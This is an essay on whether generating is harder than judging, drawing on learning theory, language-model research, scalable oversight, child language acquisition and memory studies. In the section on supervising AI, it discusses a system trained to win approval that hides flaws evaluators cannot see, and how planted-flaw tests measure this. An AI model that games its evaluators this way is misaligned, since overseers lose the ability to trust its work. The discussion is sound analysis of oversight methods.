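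Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put a judge into the same game. The judge sees the opponent's examples and can ask whether any given string is among a language model's possible outputs. It has to decide whether all of those outputs belong to the true language. They proved that this is possible only for lists on which a learner can win Gold's game. With the evenly spaced numbers, then, a learner can eventually generate without error, but no judge can reliably detect whether a model makes errors. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with a different list, the multiples of each whole number. A judge can in fact succeed there, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on the right number.)

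The judge's task is stricter than the generator's in one respect, because the judge has to assess a whole set of outputs at once. If it only had to assess single strings, it could reject each string until that string appeared among the examples. It would eventually be right about every string, but it would be useless for new ones because it would reject them all, valid or not.

Karbasi and colleagues also show that detection becomes possible for every numbered list of languages if the judge sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, because each wrong language on the list eventually conflicts with some example. With valid examples alone, the judge can't find the language's boundary, but a generator doesn't need to find it as long as it stays well inside.

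A fixed number of labelled examples isn't always enough for a learner to succeed. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, compare generating strings with sorting new ones into valid and invalid. They call the second task prediction, though it is a form of judging, and prove that either task can be possible without the other. Suppose a language contains all the even numbers and some unknown finite set of odd ones. A generator can keep writing even numbers for ever, but no fixed number of labelled examples is enough for a judge to reliably classify the odd numbers it hasn't seen.

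The reverse, judging well without being able to generate, can happen when languages come in pairs that overlap only in part. A generator that has seen only the shared strings has to guess which language its new strings should come from. If the overlap can be any size, no fixed number of examples guarantees that the generator will see a string outside it. A judge has less trouble if its test has the same mix of strings as its training, because strings that distinguish the two languages will be rare in the test if they were rare in training.

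### Knowing how likely an output is

Judging an output may also require computing its probability. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguish a generator, which produces outputs with the right frequencies, from an evaluator, which computes the probability of any given output. They found a source for which a learner can acquire a perfect generator, but probably no efficient evaluator exists.

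The source that Kearns and colleagues studied works like a board of lamps. Someone flips a row of hidden coins. Each lamp is wired to a few of the coins and lights up if at least one of them lands heads. Anyone who has the wiring diagram can generate patterns of lit lamps with the right frequencies by flipping coins. But to find the probability of a particular pattern, they have to count the sequences of flips that produce it. For example, if one lamp is wired to coins A and B and another to B and C, both light up in 5 of the 8 possible sequences. Kearns and colleagues proved that for large boards, this counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem, even when each lamp is wired to no more than three coins.

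A learner can work out the wiring only by watching the lamps. A lamp wired to two coins is dark a quarter of the time. If two such lamps are dark together an eighth of the time, they depend on three coins in total, so they must share one. Kearns and colleagues describe an algorithm that compares groups of lamps this way to work out all the wiring. It runs in a reasonable time if each lamp is wired to only a few coins.

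The coins and lamps are a weaker example of generating without judging than they seem, because only a pattern's exact probability is infeasible to compute. It is easy to tell whether the pattern is possible. We set every coin wired to a dark lamp to tails and all the others to heads, then check that the remaining lamps light up.

Naor proved the converse in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*. For some sources, a learner can efficiently acquire an evaluator but can't feasibly find a generator that even approximates the right frequencies. Digital signatures illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a source issues random messages and signs each with a secret key, and that each message has only one valid signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, so they know that all correctly signed messages are equally probable and that wrongly signed ones have probability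 zero. But they can't sign a new message without the secret key.

Examples in both directions show that neither ability always comes first. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, therefore asks about learners that can handle every source up to a certain complexity. In his terms, a learner creates if it hears Beethoven's music and produces more like it, and appreciates if it sees which pieces Alice likes and predicts whether she will like others. He proves that if a method could learn to create from every such source, it could also learn every taste of similar complexity. It could learn to imitate the process that produces pieces together with Alice's verdicts. Because it could do this for every such source, it could also run such processes backwards, which is enough to find a rule for her verdicts.

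Xiao shows that for narrower classes, creating can be easy to learn while appreciating is hard, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Those assumptions also rule out his all-purpose learner, so we can infer little from the theorem about any particular domain, such as music.

### When the generator's own probabilities are the judge

A language model, unlike the board of lamps, computes the probability of any text as part of writing it. In the theorem introduced earlier, Kalai and colleagues use this probability to build a judge, which accepts any string to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The generating error is at least twice that judge's error, minus |V|/|E| and δ. Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of possible errors, and δ is the difference between how often the model writes strings that its judge accepts and how often those strings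 occur in real text.

The proof uses the judge's mistakes to draw conclusions about the generator. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid strings that are common in real text, the model gives those strings too little probability. Valid strings below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of the missing probability in total. The rest goes to errors unless the model gives the strings above the threshold more probability than they have in real text, which makes δ large.

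The theorem therefore also limits how badly a good generator can judge. If 4% of a model's outputs are errors and the two correction terms add up to 2%, its judging error is at most 3%.

This is compatible with the learner that writes only strings of even length. Suppose half of real text were strings of odd length. The learner's judge would wrongly reject all of them, but δ would be about a half, so the theorem would still allow a generating error of zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more practical example, a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never errs, but its output is very different from the training text.

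Pretraining pushes models away from this solution. If a model gave too much total probability to the strings above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce its loss, so training tends to keep δ small. Later reinforcement learning can undo this. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The theorem therefore constrains a newly pretrained model much more tightly than a finished chatbot.

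When δ is small, a model's failures to judge which text is correct lead to errors in the text it generates. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that chooses each word based only on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. Missing facts also cause errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, and a model can't work out a birthday that isn't in its training text.

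The theorem's test of judging is easy in one respect, because the wrong candidates are drawn at random from all possible errors. A model could pass it and still accept wrong candidates that closely resemble correct ones. The theorem also concerns judgments based on the model's probabilities, and the model may give a different verdict when asked in words.

### Can people supervise work they couldn't do?

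In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) argued that judging is easier than generating in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can choose between phones they couldn't build. He also argued that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, so AI systems could do much of it and people could check the results.

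Leike acknowledged exceptions, mostly from cryptography. It's easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can check them but only the key holder can make them.

Critics of this view say its support from computer science depends on which problems we look at. Even if P ≠ NP, that concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Everyday examples may be biased in the same way, because people prefer to buy things and hold contests when they can judge the results. Reviewing a paper also seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

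Defenders reply that a supervisor can reject outputs that are hard to judge and insist on ones that come with evidence she can check. If she asks for a program that halts and receives one whose halting depends on Goldbach's conjecture, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. If she wants a pile of sand more than six inches high and the pile is barely over, she can ask for a taller one instead of measuring more carefully.

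I think this reply is right about halting, and it gives the judge the same freedom that made generating easy.

It also has the same drawback of limiting breadth. A supervisor who rejects everything she can't check will receive only work that comes with evidence she can follow, and some of the work she needs may not come with such evidence.

Leike proposes widening the range of what people can check by giving them AI assistants. If one model writes a large program, another can look for bugs and report the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. Confirming such a report is much easier than finding the bug, because one failing input proves that the bug exists. If the second model finds nothing, its result is harder to confirm, because proving that a program has no bugs takes an argument that covers every input. Leike accepts that an assistant might miss problems, and that knowing when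 to trust it is a central unsolved difficulty.

Sending work back for revision adds a risk when the generator is trying to win approval. If it keeps revising until the supervisor sees no problem, the final version may be sound, or it may have a flaw she can't see. As with the imperfect judges in the last section, which outcome is more likely depends on how often she accepts bad work and how rare good work is.

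The two sides also disagree about how common such invisible flaws are. Defenders point to contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. They find that laypeople can usually recognise the trick soon after someone points it out. Critics answer that nobody would notice the tricks people can't recognise, so the lack of recorded examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Critics also cite juries, which they believe often reach wrong verdicts even though each side's lawyers point out the flaws in the other's case. Defenders respond that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They add that researchers can settle a dispute about software by carrying out the attack.

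Leike described a way to measure how well evaluators find flaws, with and without an AI assistant. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a real answer, then show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy at random. In an experiment of this kind with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. The method works only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble real ones. A system trained to win approval will tend to produce flaws that its evaluators miss, so the people or models planting flaws must be equally good at hiding them for the test to show how evaluators would do against such a system.

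## Is predicting text harder than writing it?

A writer needs only one acceptable continuation, while a predictor has to allow for everything that writer might put next. Suppose a food critic describing a soup picks at random from ten adjectives that would do equally well. Any choice she makes will be acceptable, but the best possible predictor can only give each adjective a probability of one tenth. If it has to name one, it will be right one time in ten.

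Researchers often measure a predictor by its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. With ten equally likely adjectives, the loss is always log 10, or about 2.3, and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 10 therefore means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely options. Lower is better, and a predictor that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1. If the critic wrote "rich" half the time and used the other nine words equally often, a predictor that knew her habits would have a perplexity of 6.

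Suppose a second critic always writes "rich" in her own reviews. Asked to predict the first critic, who picks at random, she gives "rich" a probability of 91% and the other nine words 1% each. Her perplexity is about 64, even though her own reviews read well. One good word is enough to write them, but to predict the first critic well she would need all ten words and some idea of how often that critic uses each.

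A poor score doesn't prove that a task takes much ability, though. If the critic chooses at random from ten words, nobody can get a perplexity below 10, and anyone with the list can match that. To show that predicting takes more ability than writing, we need texts where a more able predictor would keep scoring better.

### Text that records hidden work

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gave several examples of texts that are harder to predict than to write. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) One is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer could start from the primes, but a predictor reading from left to right has to factor the product. Another is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a code that a computer can quickly calculate from a text but can't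 feasibly turn back into the text.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down the result, which a predictor would have to foresee. An author may spend days on a page, while a model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token. A predictor also has to know people well enough to expect the particular mistakes they make without trying. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT models are trained on a harder task than being a human.

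The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that we can infer little about what a model will learn by looking at what its loss function rewards. Many people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. Random mistakes are similarly hard to predict. If a mistake is systematic, the simplest way to predict it may be to imitate the process that caused it, in which case predicting the text takes about as much ability as writing it.

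A follow-up under Kulveit's comment called the comparison a type error, because neither "predicting text" nor "being a human" has a difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is clearly harder than getting by as a typical person. But people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at being a human, so neither task is simply harder at those levels.

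Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you play. To play perfectly you would have to break the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can ignore the message and win a third of the time without doing anything difficult. Christiano agreed that getting a perfect score on GPT-4's training task would be far harder than being a human, but he thought that reaching GPT-4's actual score was probably much easier than doing the human task as well as humans do.

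Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting the specific argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Kulveit had already accepted that this argument is wrong. In a later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader took the disputed sentence to mean only that the training task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. The reader added that the same is true of chess and of calculating digits of pi.

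Yudkowsky is right on that reading, but almost every task leaves such room, so the point gives no general reason to think predicting is harder than writing. The prime and hash examples do give a reason to think so for texts that present a result before the information that makes it easy to produce. A model can still do well on average while failing on all such texts, because they are a tiny part of what people write.

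### How well people predict

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked sixty participants to predict passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one token at a time. Participants saw the right answer after each guess. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour.

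Over 18,530 guesses, the players averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, though the blog post on the experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gives 49%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice seemed to help little. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

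Part of the models' lead may come from dividing text into tokens, which people don't normally think in. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also cite an earlier study of predictions on a podcast transcript, where a group of 50 people had a combined accuracy of 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

Accuracy measures only a person's top guess, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, they showed 54 participants a passage and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by GPT-2 small. Participants estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the true one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

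Comparisons like these are enough to work out a probability. If someone thinks the true word is twice as likely as one rival and four times as likely as the only other, she is giving it a probability of

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ≈ 57%.

A full calculation would compare the true token with every other token in the vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues instead sampled other tokens from GPT-2 and weighted the answers to make up for those they left out.

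People did worse than all the models on this measure too, even one with only two layers and 14 million parameters. Their estimated perplexity was above the range of 7 to 60 per token that the blog post derives from Claude Shannon's 1950 experiment. For comparison, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 on a different collection of text, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had about 12.

The perplexity result is less reliable than the accuracy result. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The scoring also penalises people who have a good sense of what comes next but can't express their confidence as a number. The accuracy game doesn't have these problems, and it gave the same ranking.

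These players could presumably all write a clear paragraph, so fluent writing doesn't require good prediction by a language model's standards. The small models suggest the converse. They predicted better than people, but Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherently than GPT-2, so predicting better than a person isn't enough to write as well as one. (They didn't test anyone's writing, and rely here on what was generally known about GPT-2.)

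Their explanation is that a model has to use its parameters on everything that might help it guess the next token, while a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A reader cares whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives as much weight to guessing "rainy" and "capital". A small model can get much better at prediction by learning common phrases and habits of style and still lose track of a story.

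### Turning a predictor into a writer

Although good writers can be poor predictors, a perfect predictor can always write as people do. Suppose people answer a certain request with "hot soup" 30% of the time, "hot stew" 30% and "cold soup" 40%. A perfect predictor gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, and after "hot" it gives "soup" and "stew" 0.5 each. After "cold" it gives "soup" a probability of 1. If we draw one word at a time with these probabilities, "hot soup" comes up 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, and the other two answers also come up as often as people write them.

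Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that sampling one token at a time from the correct next-token probabilities works for any distribution over texts, however much planning went into them. This also applies to the digital signatures described earlier. The public key lets us check a finished signature, but it doesn't give the probability of the next digit of an unfinished one. A predictor that could supply those probabilities could forge signatures.

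A generator built this way writes only as well as the people it predicts. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose to a chess engine. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often state the outcome first. If the training games begin by naming the winner, we can start a new game with "white wins" and have the model predict the moves.

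Starting a predictor from "white wins" improves its play less than one might expect. Suppose white players choose a strong move in half their games and win 60% of those, and choose a weak move in the other half and win 40%. The strong move then appears in 60% of the games they win, so an exact predictor that starts from "white wins" will play it 60% of the time instead of 50%, which is better than the average player but far from perfect.

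Real predictors aren't exact, and their average score can hide a failure at the one step that matters. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a path puzzle. Suppose five chains of ten links each lead out from a central point. The model gets a jumbled list of all the links and has to write out the chain that ends at a given goal. The easy solution is to start at the goal and trace the chain back to the centre.

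During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each point. After the first step, it can find each next step by following the only link onwards, so it can get nine of the ten steps right without using the goal. Only the first step requires tracing back from the goal, and the training data gives the model too little help to learn how to do that. If it guesses the first step, it predicts 92% of all steps correctly but writes the right path only one time in five.

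Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in both the Transformer, which most language models use, and a newer design called Mamba. In some settings, a model did learn the puzzle when they trained it to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the correct path. A perfect next-token predictor would also have chosen the right first step, so the fault lay in training the model one token at a time.

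### Do small errors ruin long outputs?

Even an accurate predictor makes some errors, and a long text gives it many chances to make them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that this dooms models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

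P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% after 69 tokens and to 13% after 200. With an error rate of 0.1%, it falls to 50% after about 690 tokens. To have an even chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without an error, a model could make no more than about one error per 14,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

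Errors could compound because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If it is describing a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen has been captured, it may choose later moves as if the queen were gone. Books of chess analysis rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has had little practice continuing from one.

The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. A wrong prediction also doesn't always make the answer wrong. If a model describes the critic's soup with a different adjective from hers, it has predicted the wrong word, but its answer is still correct. We therefore can't use the 44% of tokens that GPT-3 guessed wrongly as an estimate of e.

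Assuming that errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is 1%, yet 90% of its answers contain no error, whatever their length. The formula would give 13% for answers of 200 tokens. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

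Recovery matters even more for long texts. Miranda suggests treating the model as switching between two states, on track and off track. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance of getting back at each step it spends off track, it will be on track about 91% of the time in the long run. That isn't enough for a proof in which every line has to be right, but it may be enough if the model can go back and replace bad lines. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* adds that a text can differ from anything in the training data without being incoherent or false.

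A checker can make recovery reliable. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof without an error only 12% of the time. If a program checks each step and the model retries the ones that fail, it will finish almost every time, with about 22 attempts in total. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point about LeCun's argument, noting that a model may have learned to predict a good plan even if it often makes mistakes carrying it out, and that a procedure that checks and backtracks could recover the plan. In the path puzzle, where the model hasn't learned to find the first step, such a procedure can only try the chains one after another.

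Longer outputs can also make a model more accurate. Christiano pointed out that we can ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write while thinking it through step by step. The second lets the model copy useful steps of human reasoning and build on each result. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering in the word-listing experiment described earlier, the gap between its scores for judging and listing almost disappeared. If every extra token only added a risk of error, the reasoning should have made its answers worse.

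The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models against LeCun in a discussion by noting that they solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. Such problems require long arguments, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof. These successes are strong evidence against the claim that models writing one token at a time must fail at long tasks, but they don't show whether the models rarely make serious errors or make them often and correct them.

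Miranda proposes to test this by measuring how success falls as outputs get longer and comparing the results with LeCun's formula and the two-state model. He reports no measurements yet. The tasks would have to differ only in the number of steps, because longer problems are usually harder in other ways too, and a model might do worse on them even if its errors didn't compound.

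## Do people understand before they can produce?

Infants understand many words months before they say them. This order is well established, but there is weaker support for the conclusions people often draw from it, that producing language needs much more ability than understanding it and that generating in other domains must also be harder than judging.

In *Early lexical development*, Helen Benedict (1979) compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 they said. They understood 50 words at 13 months and said 50 at 18 months. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories* reports how much of a fixed list of words 77 infants understood and said. At 15 months they understood about 51% of the list and said 6%. At 18 months they understood 61% and said 17%, and by 24 months they said about 48%.

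Production looks much harder if we measure this gap in words than if we measure it in months. At 15 months the infants understood more than eight times as many words as they said. But by 24 months they could say nearly as many words as they had understood at 15 months, so production was only about nine months behind.

Children don't say their words in the order they learned to understand them. For *Production Is Only Half the Story*, Alcock (2017) interviewed the parents of 208 infants learning two East African languages. Verbs made up 15% of the first words the infants understood but less than 10% of the first words they said. If infants said words in the same order they came to understand them, only later, the two shares should have been about the same.

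### How tests can flatter comprehension

Parents supply many of these figures by ticking words on a checklist. A parent who says "get your shoes" while holding a coat may credit the child with knowing "shoes", although the coat was enough of a hint. In *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) used a 418-word version of the checklist that counts a word as said only if the child also understands it, so a child's production score can't be higher than their comprehension score.

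Some parents of children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes spatial tasks especially hard, have told researchers that their children say many words they don't understand. D'Souza and colleagues used a checklist that leaves such words out and still found an unusually small gap between how many words these children understood and how many they said. Of 67 children with the syndrome, 47 said more words than the researchers would expect from typical children who understood as many. Only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome did.

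Laboratory tests remove most of the hints that parents give, but they add a second picture, which can introduce a different hint. Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds*, showed 42 infants pairs of pictures while a voice named one picture in each pair. Overall, the infants didn't look more at the named picture. They did better when one of the two words was much more common than the other. An infant may be able to match a familiar sound to a familiar object without knowing what the word means. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* also found no word knowledge without such frequency cues.

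Older children don't seem to need this help. *Young Toddlers' Word Comprehension Is Flexible and Efficient* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2013) tested whether toddlers averaging 21 months old name pictures to themselves and then wait for a matching word. If they do, a child who has silently called a cup of juice "cup" should be slow to react to "juice". The toddlers found such pictures as quickly and accurately as pictures with one obvious name, such as an apple, so they seem to look up the meaning of the word they hear. Their knowledge could still be vague, since a child who thinks "juice" means any drink will choose correctly when the other picture shows a shoe.

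### Words in a second language

Tests of second-language vocabulary can separate two differences that infant studies usually mix together. One is the direction, from a foreign word to its meaning or from a meaning to the foreign word. The other is whether the learner has to supply the answer or can choose it from a list. An English speaker learning the Spanish word "perro" could take four tests:

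| | Choose from a list | Supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Given "perro" | Pick "dog" | Write "dog" |
| Given "dog" | Pick "perro" | Write "perro" |

In 2004, Laufer and Goldstein gave 435 learners of English all four kinds of test. Choosing the meaning was easiest, followed by choosing the foreign word, supplying the meaning and supplying the foreign word. The order was the same for common and rare words. Learners therefore found it easier to choose the foreign word for a meaning than to supply the meaning of a foreign word, even though speaking goes from meaning to word and understanding goes from word to meaning. Much of the apparent advantage of comprehension may come from letting people choose an answer instead of supplying one.

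The bottom row of the table gives the fairest comparison between generating and judging, because both tasks begin with the same request and only one supplies candidates. *The New Computer Adaptive Test of Size and Strength (CATSS)* (Aviad-Levitzky, Laufer and Goldstein, 2019) describes a later test built on the assumption that the four kinds of knowledge form a scale, so that a learner who can do a harder task with a word can also do the easier ones. Such a scale shows which task is harder but not by how much, because the size of the gap depends on the wrong options in the list.

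Laufer and Nation (1999) point out that some learners do well on a vocabulary test but don't use the full range of their words in free writing. They may be unable to produce those words, or they may prefer words they feel sure of. A writer can avoid a gap in her vocabulary by saying something else, which a reader can't do. Counting the words in an essay can therefore underestimate how many a learner could produce, while checking the essay for mistakes can overestimate how well she knows the language.

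### Speaking correctly before understanding

Children sometimes use a form correctly well before they interpret it correctly. According to *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, they say "him" and "her" from age two or three, but before age six they usually don't understand pronouns as adults do. For example, many young children accept that "Ernie is washing him" can mean Ernie is washing himself. Yet Bergmann, Paulus and Fikkert (2010) note in *A closer look at pronoun comprehension* that four-year-olds use "him" and "himself" appropriately in their own speech.

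Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers argue that a theory of grammar has to treat the speaker's task and the hearer's task separately to explain why children can use a word correctly but misunderstand it. A speaker starts with a meaning and looks for the best form, while a hearer starts with a form and looks for the best meaning. A child who wants to say that Ernie is washing himself picks "himself" because it fits that meaning best, and uses "him" for anyone else. To understand "him", a hearer also has to work out what the speaker would have said if they had meant Ernie, which is "himself". If young children can't yet do this, they will use "him" correctly but still misunderstand it when others say it.

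Verb endings show a similar pattern. In many languages, children master endings like the one in "jumps" early in their own speech, but *Asymmetries in the acquisition of subject-verb agreement in Dutch* (2014) reports that they don't understand what such endings indicate about number before age five. One possible reason is that hearers seldom need them. In "the dogs jump", the noun already shows that there is more than one dog. The hearer has to rely on the verb only in a sentence like "the sheep jump", where the noun could be singular or plural.

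Production isn't ahead of comprehension in every respect. Zesiger and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of French pronouns in children*, found that children of about four made nearly 30% errors in producing the gender of pronouns and did no better than chance in comprehending it. The children also seemed to treat the masculine as the default, so some of their correct masculine pronouns may have come from habit.

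These exceptions, like following a Spanish film, involve comprehension rather than judging. To interpret "him", a child has to come up with a meaning instead of assessing one she is given. The usual evidence that comprehension comes before production has the same limitation, since it doesn't test judging either.

Brain damage can also affect production and comprehension separately. Aphasia is a loss of language ability, often after a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with great effort but can often follow everyday conversation. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, with many wrong or invented words, and understand much less.

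Aphasia does not cleanly separate understanding language from producing it. Someone with Broca's aphasia may understand "the boy ate the apple" but not "the boy was chased by the girl", because they can use common sense to work out who ate what but not who chased whom. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense, so they are a poor example of producing language well without understanding it. Aphasia is good evidence that the two abilities rely partly on different brain processes, but it doesn't show which needs more knowledge.

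### Recall and recognition

Memory experiments come closer to comparing generating with judging, because they can test both on the same items. In a recall test, people reproduce words they studied earlier, with or without a hint. In a recognition test, they pick out the studied words from among others. They usually do better at recognition. Endel Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968) gives two standard reasons. A recognition test leaves fewer alternatives to choose from, and identifying an item takes less information than reproducing it.

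Psychologists developed a more specific explanation, the generate-then-recognise account. On this view, people recall a word by a generate-and-test method, searching memory for candidates and checking each for a trace of having appeared on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. Recall needs everything recognition needs plus a successful search, so nobody should be able to recall a word they can't recognise.

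Tulving showed that people can sometimes recall words they fail to recognise. He had 16 students learn 48 word pairs, such as "tooth" with "ache" and "air" with "port". They saw the first word of each pair and had to supply the second, and they practised until they had twice gone through the whole list without a mistake. He then gave them a sheet with those 48 second words and 48 new ones and asked them to tick the words they had learned, taking as long as they liked. On average, they missed 4.6 of the words they had just recalled.

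Some of these misses may reflect caution. The students ticked fewer than one new word each on average, so they might have found more of the old ones if they had been willing to guess. Tulving swapped the old and new words for half the students to control for a preference for particular words, but this didn't control for caution.

Tulving and Donald Thomson produced a much larger effect in 1973, in an experiment that Hannon and Craik (2001) describe in *Encoding specificity revisited*. It had four stages:

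1. People studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER". They had to remember the word in capitals, and the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. These often included "water".
3. They circled any words in their own lists that they remembered studying in capitals.
4. They saw "whisky" again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

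Participants recognised only 24% of the studied words that they had written down themselves, but recalled 63% when given the original hints. Generating candidates and then checking them, as the account describes, worked much less well than recalling the words from the right hints.

Tulving and Thomson explained this by how people store words. Someone who studies "whisky–WATER" stores water as a drink. Seeing "whisky" again reminds them of that memory, but seeing "water" in a list of words prompted by "lake" makes them think of something to swim in. Hannon and Craik support this explanation by noting that nobody in the 1973 experiment recognised "water", "cold" or "light", while more than half the people who wrote down "queen" recognised it.

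Hannon and Craik's own experiments only partly supported the explanation. In the first, people studied a target word such as WOMAN with a word of similar meaning ("milkmaid") or a contrasting one ("groom"). They later generated the target from a similar word ("female") or a contrasting one ("man"). Recognition was 46% when both words were similar to the target and 53% when both contrasted with it. As expected, it fell to 32% when the study word contrasted and the later word was similar, but it stayed at 46% when the study word was similar and the later word contrasted.

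The 1973 result rules out the simplest generate-then-recognise account. Defenders of the account revised it by supposing that memory has a separate entry for each sense of a word. In that version, a person may check the entry for lake water, find no trace of the list there, and never check the entry for drinking water.

This version predicts that the effect will disappear for words with only one entry. In earlier experiments, it had remained for words with a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus". Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, objected that people know more than one kind of cactus, so he used surnames instead. He asked 24 students to circle the famous names in a list, then gave them hints such as "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore" and asked for the surname. For common surnames like Cooper, the students had failed to recognise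 about 35% of the names they could recall. For rare ones like Kierkegaard, the figure was 1.4%, or two failures. Overall recognition was almost the same for both groups, so the rare names weren't simply easier.

Muter's result is good evidence for the revised account, though he acknowledges that other theories can explain it. Either way, the effect depends on the hints. Tulving pointed out that people can't recall more words than they recognise when both tests give the same hints. If people saw "whisky" beside "water" in the recognition test, anyone who could recall the pair would also recognise it. The finding shows that a good hint can help more than seeing the right answer, but it gives no reason to think that recalling a word takes less knowledge than recognising it.

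### Would the human causes apply to a machine?

Someone who can't recall a colleague's name may recognize it at once on hearing it, because a candidate answer can itself be a hint. A language model gets similar help when a question contains the answer, so the gap between its ability to state facts and its ability to confirm them may resemble the gap between recall and recognition. Tulving and Thomson's result suggests a limit to this help, because a model might also fail to confirm a fact when the question is worded differently from the text it learned from.

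Having fewer options raises the scores of both people and machines. An infant shown two pictures will pick the right one half the time by chance, so infants' scores need the same correction for guessing as a model's judgments.

Partial knowledge can also let children understand a word before they can produce it. A child who knows only that a giraffe is an animal can choose a giraffe over a spoon, and a child who remembers only that the word starts with a "j" sound can choose "giraffe" over "elephant". Neither child can name the animal. Naming it requires more information, though how much more depends on how accurate the answer must be. A parent may accept "raffe", but a spelling test requires every letter. Neural networks can also store part of a fact, so this cause applies fully to them.

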